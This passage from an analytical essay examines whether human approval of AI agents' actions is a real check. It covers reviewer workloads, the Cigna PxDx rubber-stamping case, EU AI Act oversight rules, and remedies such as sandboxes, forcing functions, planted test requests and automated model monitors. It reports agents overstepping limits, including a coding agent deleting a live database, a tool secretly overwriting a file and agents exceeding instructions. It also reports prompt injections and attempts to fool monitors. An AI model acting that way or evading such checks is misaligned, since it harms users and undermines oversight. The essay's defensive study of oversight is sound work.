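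Even a modest loss of skill in the underlying work could matter, because that skill seems to help people catch errors, as it did for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise and keep track of as they happen. This difference will make it harder for people to adapt to agents, but it doesn't mean they will fail.

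Skill loss also can't explain most of the poor results so far. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before supervising agents could have eroded their skills. If overseeing agents does erode those skills, it will further reduce an already low catch rate.

### How many reviewers would it take?

A manager can work out before hiring anybody whether a review job is possible. The number of people needed is

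agents × requests per agent per hour × seconds per request / 3,600.

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour that need approval. If each of these 1,000 requests takes 30 seconds to review, the company has about 8.3 hours of reviewing to do every hour. It would need at least nine people reviewing without pause.

Thirty seconds isn't generous, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took longer with the full log. The table shows how many staff are needed to handle the same 1,000 requests at different speeds, including the volunteers' median times with two of the screens.

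| Time per request | Reviewers needed, with no breaks |
|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 1 |
| 16 seconds (short description) | 4.4 |
| 30 seconds | 8.3 |
| 39 seconds (full log) | 10.8 |

Nobody can review all day without a break, so staffing has to allow for rest. If reviewers alternated half an hour of reviewing with half an hour of other work, the company would need about 17 of them at 30 seconds per request. The half-hour limit comes from monitoring displays on which little happens, so it may not be right for prompts that demand an answer.

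At $60 an hour, 8.3 reviewers cost $500 an hour, or $10 for each agent. The agents also lose time, since on average about eight of them would be waiting for somebody to read their requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a team of nine would receive about one harmful request an hour, so each reviewer would see roughly one in a nine-hour day.

A manager who finds this too expensive can have the agents ask for approval less often. If the manager instead gives all the requests to one person, the manager has allowed 3.6 seconds for each, even if the written policy requires careful review. The reviewer can't be at fault for failing to read a log in that time, since even a perfectly attentive person couldn't do it.

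The fault is harder to place when reviewers have enough time. Anthropic's testers didn't have to keep up with 50 agents, and most of them still approved the dangerous command. If a reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse, and the evidence is on the screen, pressing "Yes" without looking is closer to misuse or disuse than to abuse. If the evidence isn't on the screen, as with the `./tool` command that secretly overwrote a source file, the product's designers are at fault and extra reviewers won't help.

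### 1.2 seconds per claim

In a case that didn't involve AI agents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents and former employees, Cigna's computer checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses it would cover. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch and without opening the patient's file.

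Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Reading each file for five minutes would have taken about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months.

The speed seems to have been part of the design. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Unlike the engineers in Bainbridge's plants, who left operators with an impossible task because they hadn't thought about it, Muney had thought about the cost of real review and considered it inefficient.

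Cigna disputes this account, and told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap procedures. Cigna also says that the system only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in the trade publication Becker's Payer Issues, Cigna added that patients have already been treated when the review takes place, that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

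Some of these points answer a different criticism. A small share of claims can still amount to 300,000, and simple software can produce empty approval as easily as AI can. The main disagreement is over what the doctors did before they signed, and no court has settled it. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of a class action continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them. Courthouse News notes that a judge doesn't decide who is right at that stage. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August shows that the two sides were still taking witnesses' evidence and that the court had set the trial for November 2027.

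A doctor who reviews properly in such a workplace may look like a poor worker. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, republished a news report about another kind of review at Cigna. A doctor named Day checked medical records, guidelines and studies before she denied a request, and found errors in the files nurses had prepared for her. She cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. An organisation that counts approvals per hour would penalise its most careful reviewers of AI agents in the same way.

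### What European law asks for

Cigna's doctors signed because state rules required a doctor to decide. The wording of the European Union's AI Act matters because the Act will require human oversight of many AI systems.

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of what people use them for. An agent that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while one that edits the code of an online shop normally isn't. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, such as in law enforcement.

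The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness helps a little, as Skitka found when she taught crews about these errors, but it doesn't give more time to an overseer who has 3.6 seconds per request. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

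Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that one reviewer for 50 agents lacks that support, and that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of requests per person, so companies can't be sure how much review is enough until regulators or courts decide.

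None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The wording of the duty is unchanged in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

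The same regulation weakened a duty that was already in force. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones.

### When oversight protects the system

A rule that requires a human approver may do harm if the approver can't do the job. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms to make or guide decisions. He found that the policies relied on people to catch a system's errors, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. An agency can then justify a flawed system it otherwise couldn't by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green proposes that agencies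 show, before they adopt a system, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then submit that evidence to public review.

Johannes Walter, of the German economic research institute ZEW, makes a similar complaint in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that one reason to keep operators was that the public wouldn't accept dangerous systems without them. If the operator's check is empty, the public has accepted the system on the strength of a protection it doesn't have.

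Green's argument is strongest where the alternative is not to use the system at all. It is weaker for a company that will run its agents either way, since removing a poor reviewer wouldn't make the company more cautious.

The approver may also be blamed when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest a failure in an automated system can absorb the blame, even when that person had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

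Approval prompts make it easy to blame an employee for a badly designed job. After an accident, the company's records will show that a named employee pressed "Yes" at a particular time, but probably not that 40 other requests were waiting or that the prompt left out the one fact that mattered.

Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. CSET notes that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for crashes, but often blame the software when a car was partly driving itself. In another case CSET describes, people were blamed for the software's errors. The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches, and 736 of them were wrongly prosecuted. They weren't supervising the software, so they weren't quite a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, but they too were blamed because other people trusted a machine.

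### Why keep a human approver at all?

One reason to have a human approve an agent's actions is that somebody has to answer for them, and no one can sue or fire a language model. But holding people responsible does most good when they can change the outcome. The manager who set the workload can do that, unlike the reviewer with 3.6 seconds. So the person held responsible needn't be the one pressing "Yes".

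Another is contestability, meaning that people harmed by a decision can challenge it. A signature alone does little to help them do so. ProPublica describes a patient, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. The patient won after seven months because an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most patients would never reach an independent review.

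Lumbroso points out that someone who understands nothing about an agent's work can still approve or reject it. He wants every important decision recorded along with what would have changed it. If an agent reports that it kept the newer version of a file because the older one referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, anyone can check whether that is true. Human decisions need such records too. Lumbroso cites a study of judges in Virginia who saw the same risk scores for offenders but used their discretion in racially uneven ways. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

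The third reason is deterrence, which even a poor reviewer may provide. An employee tempted to have an agent read colleagues' messages may hesitate if someone else must approve the request. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of such requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and each request is an independent chance, an employee who tries ten times has a 77% chance of being caught at least once. The real figure could be much lower, because a reviewer who approved the first request may well approve the next nine. The prospect of being caught also would not prevent an honest misreading by the agent.

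Warning reviewers that they will be held to account looks less promising, since it didn't measurably help airline pilots. It might work better on managers, who make the staffing decision in advance and have time to think. A manager who expected to answer for the workload after an accident would have a reason to calculate beforehand whether reviewers could handle it.

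## What keeps approval a real check?

When reviewers can't keep up with an agent's requests, a company can limit what the agent can damage, have it ask less often, make reviewers think harder, keep them in practice, or have a model do the checking. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on AI agents. For others, the best evidence comes from studies of older automation or of people taking advice from a computer.

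### Limiting what the agent can damage

A sandbox that keeps the agent from reaching the network or files outside its project reduces the harm a bad command can do, whether or not anyone read the command. In the earlier rule for when reading a prompt is worthwhile, this lowers L, the loss that refusing would prevent, so users can reasonably leave more prompts unread.

Agents often need the access a sandbox removes. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because users must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, warn that users keep widening an agent's limits by clicking "always allow", and that products offer no good way to narrow them again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a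 live database during a development task, in a sandbox that let it change live data.

A sandbox also can't detect whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed had seen agents exceed their instructions without leaving the permitted workspace. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries of some kind, but that doesn't show how much harm the boundaries prevent.

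### Asking only about risky actions

An agent can also ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo or affects outsiders. AWS advises letting agents read data without asking, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and using stricter forms of approval for riskier ones. If no reviewer answers in time, the system should normally block the action. AWS recommends that fixed rules, not a language model, make the final decision on which actions are risky, because an attacker could plant text that leads a model to rate a dangerous request as safe. The advice is sensible, but AWS gives no data on how well it works.

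Yan tested two ways to reduce the number of approval prompts shown to people supervising a simulated assistant. Having a model approve some of the harmless actions brought no visible improvement. In the other test, 35 participants set their own rules before the assistant started work, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

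| Arrangement | Average prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model approves some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who had to approve every action allowed only 40% of the same kinds of request. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, since the assistant didn't need to read any, but only 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose it.

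It's unclear why they approved so much. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although they reported feeling no more in control than the other groups. Yan recruited some of this group separately instead of assigning them at random, but the result was similar without those participants. The participants weren't software professionals and the session was short, so developers who see hundreds of prompts a week might benefit more from seeing fewer.

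### How often should an agent stop?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should pause during a long task so that the user can confirm its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, the participants usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Frequent pauses leave less work to search and redo, but each pause takes time.

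Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time the user still needs to spend on the task is

T(i, j) = C + A × V(j) + Σ E(m) × [D(m) + K + R(m) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time it takes to confirm the work at step j. A is the chance that the agent got all the steps since i right, which is the product of its chances of getting each one right. V(j) is the expected time from step j onward if the agent chooses its later stops as well as possible.

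The rest of the formula covers mistakes. E(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. If it is, the user spends D(m) finding it and K explaining the correction, and the agent spends R(m) redoing steps m to j. The user has then confirmed the work only up to step m − 1, so V(m − 1) is the expected time from there. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the next stop that makes T smallest.

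The time saved by stopping an agent halfway through a task depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simplified example, a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and a mistake in the first half spoils everything after it. Without a stop halfway, an agent that makes such a mistake wastes 100 seconds on the second half. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance of a mistake in the first five steps is 41%, so stopping saves about 41 seconds on average. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, stopping saves only half a second on average.

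Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The agents got between 87.5% and 93% of their steps right. With the model's stops, people finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the stops. The stops saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early, but added 4.5% when it came late.

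The experiment didn't include people who had to confirm every step, so it doesn't show how much better the model's timing is than asking for confirmation at every step. The model also assumes that users recognise a mistake whenever they check, but reviewers of agents' work often miss mistakes.

A more serious limitation for safety is that the model measures losses only in time. An agent that made one mistake in 1,000 steps would almost never stop, even if that mistake deleted a customer database. The agent also stops after it has acted, which is too late if it has sent an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of loss to the model and requiring a check on high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. If an action is irreversible, that check has to happen before the agent takes it.

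### Making people think before they approve

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept a computer's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. One forcing function made people answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it.

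| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. But across all the questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since those with forcing did better when the AI was wrong, they must have gained less from the AI when it was right. The Fort Sill students who answered before seeing the computer's answer also tended to undervalue good advice. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, as when an agent asks to delete a database.

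The study didn't find that any of the three designs worked better than the others, so there is no clear evidence that answering first is better than simply waiting.

In this study, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its approval screen by user ratings could end up with a less protective one. Later writers often cite the study as evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing, but it is weaker evidence for that. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also said they were slightly less keen to use them often, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

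Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of an agent's user in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the work, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and the rest had no extra questions.

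Ghosh and colleagues report in their abstract that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But it did significantly better only than the "what if" question, not than having no question. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who had considered the assumptions were less likely to judge the work correctly than those with no question. So there isn't yet good evidence that this kind of forcing helps people review plans. The AI in this study also only wrote text.

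Forcing might work best when the agent asks what the user wants. Before deleting old branches, for example, the agent could ask the user to name them and only then show its own list. Any difference between the lists would be obvious, and the user knows better than the agent which branches they want deleted. Asking before every command would be tedious, and people would probably stop thinking about their answers, so it makes more sense to ask only before destructive actions.

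### Keeping reviewers in practice

Employers can plant fake harmful requests among the real ones. Airports do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Planted requests give reviewers practice and let the employer measure how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss planted requests get a break, different work or more training.

If 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful and the company plants one harmful request for every 100 real ones, reviewers will see harmful requests about 11 times as often. This should make them less reluctant to refuse. But in the earlier experiment with planted letters, students improved mainly at finding the letters they had practised on, so a company would need to vary what it plants. It should also track refusals of harmless requests, because reviewers who expect traps may refuse too many.

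Planted requests measure a team's catch rate more precisely than an individual's. If one reviewer catches 10 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. With 400 planted requests across a team, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can lose its value once people work towards it.

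Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows that a company can safely plant dangerous requests, because nothing ran when a tester approved one. The experiment measured people only once and didn't test whether practice helped. In the study of hidden coding defects, programmers fixed more defects after learning how they had done on earlier tasks. This gives some reason to expect that feedback on planted requests would help.

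Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. For programmers, this might mean writing and debugging some code by hand. Parasuraman and Riley made a similar recommendation for older automation, which people monitored better after a period of manual control. Skill seems to help programmers catch an agent's errors, but that doesn't show how much manual work they need to do to maintain their skill.

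The best evidence for letting people experience failures in training also comes from older automation, in the Berlin experiment. Among programmers, the benefit of seeing a failure may have disappeared after a single success, so people who review agents' actions might need reminders throughout their work that agents can fail.

### Handing the check to a model

An automated check of an agent's actions isn't subject to boredom, and developers have tested such checks directly on agents. The check usually compares the proposed action with the user's instructions and a set of rules. Anthropic withholds from its check both the agent's explanations and the material the agent has read. Withholding the material keeps planted instructions from reaching the check directly, but it also means the check can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", for instance,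 the check may have no way to establish whether the agent looked up that job or made it up.

The check works in two stages. A quick filter stops anything that looks suspicious, then the model reasons through those cases more carefully. In March 2026, Anthropic published results for each stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
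| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminated false blocks but let more harmful actions through. The check became more reluctant to block, but it also got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, since d' on the first two measures rose from about 2.9 to 3.6. The estimated d' for Anthropic's human testers was about 0.8, although they faced different actions.

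The 17% is based on 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. The data thefts were invented for the test, and the harmless actions came from 10,000 that Anthropic's employees had asked agents to carry out.

If 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, a check with these rates blocks 83 of them and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly one in six blocks stops a harmful action. Most false blocks do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach.

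Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could account for that figure, since at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one.

### Evidence from attacks and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting those Anthropic had used. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the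 check's weaknesses.

The earlier figures for flagged sessions, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check, come from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. The figures are the percentages of sessions with unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

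But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and these came only from users who let Anthropic use their data. The percentages therefore depend on how many harmless sessions its safety system flagged, as well as on how much harm occurred.

Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and 63 of each contain serious harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 automated sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because blocked actions make a session more likely to be flagged, the rate is 2.4%. The automated check would look much safer, although the same amount of harm had occurred. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, and Anthropic doesn't give the rates for all sessions, which are needed to tell.

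Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against both its own agent and OpenAI's. With the automated checks on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, even without the check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about Anthropic's check.

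It is more informative about OpenAI's check, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access without the check. The check seems to have stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may do better.

### Does this just move the over-reliance?

Someone still has to decide how far to trust the automated check, and they may trust it too much. It runs in the background while the user does other work, and the user may not notice its mistakes, much as people missed the automation's mistakes in the flight simulators. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't judge how far to trust a safeguard they don't see, and that an attacker who can manipulate an agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

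They also noted that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent, and took this as evidence that developers still needed people. Four months later, Anthropic announced that such a check would become the default in Claude Code. Industry practice now supports their argument less clearly, though this doesn't prove the check is safe.

People may also respond to the check by giving agents more work, which creates more chances for harm. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes. That increase is much too small to cancel out the benefit. In the experiment with planted commands, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so agents would have to propose nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through as under human approval.

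The best reply to the objection is that people can now make fewer, larger decisions. Instead of approving hundreds of commands, a security team can decide which actions no agent may take, which servers agents may use and which changes still need a person's approval. The team can also test the automated check on thousands of planted commands and repeat the test after every update. Nobody could test a human reviewer that thoroughly, partly because the reviewer would get tired.

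Larger decisions can also do more damage, since one careless rule affects every agent that uses it. Yan's participants could make such decisions but mostly chose to be asked later. A security team might do better because it would have more expertise and could study records of what its agents do, but Yan's results are a reason to test whether it does before relying on it.

Some approvals will also remain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if its check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. By then the user may not have followed the work for hours, so they will need more than the text of the next command to decide well. The screen that Hossain and colleagues tested would suit this situation, because it connects the agent's earlier steps to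 what the next one would do.
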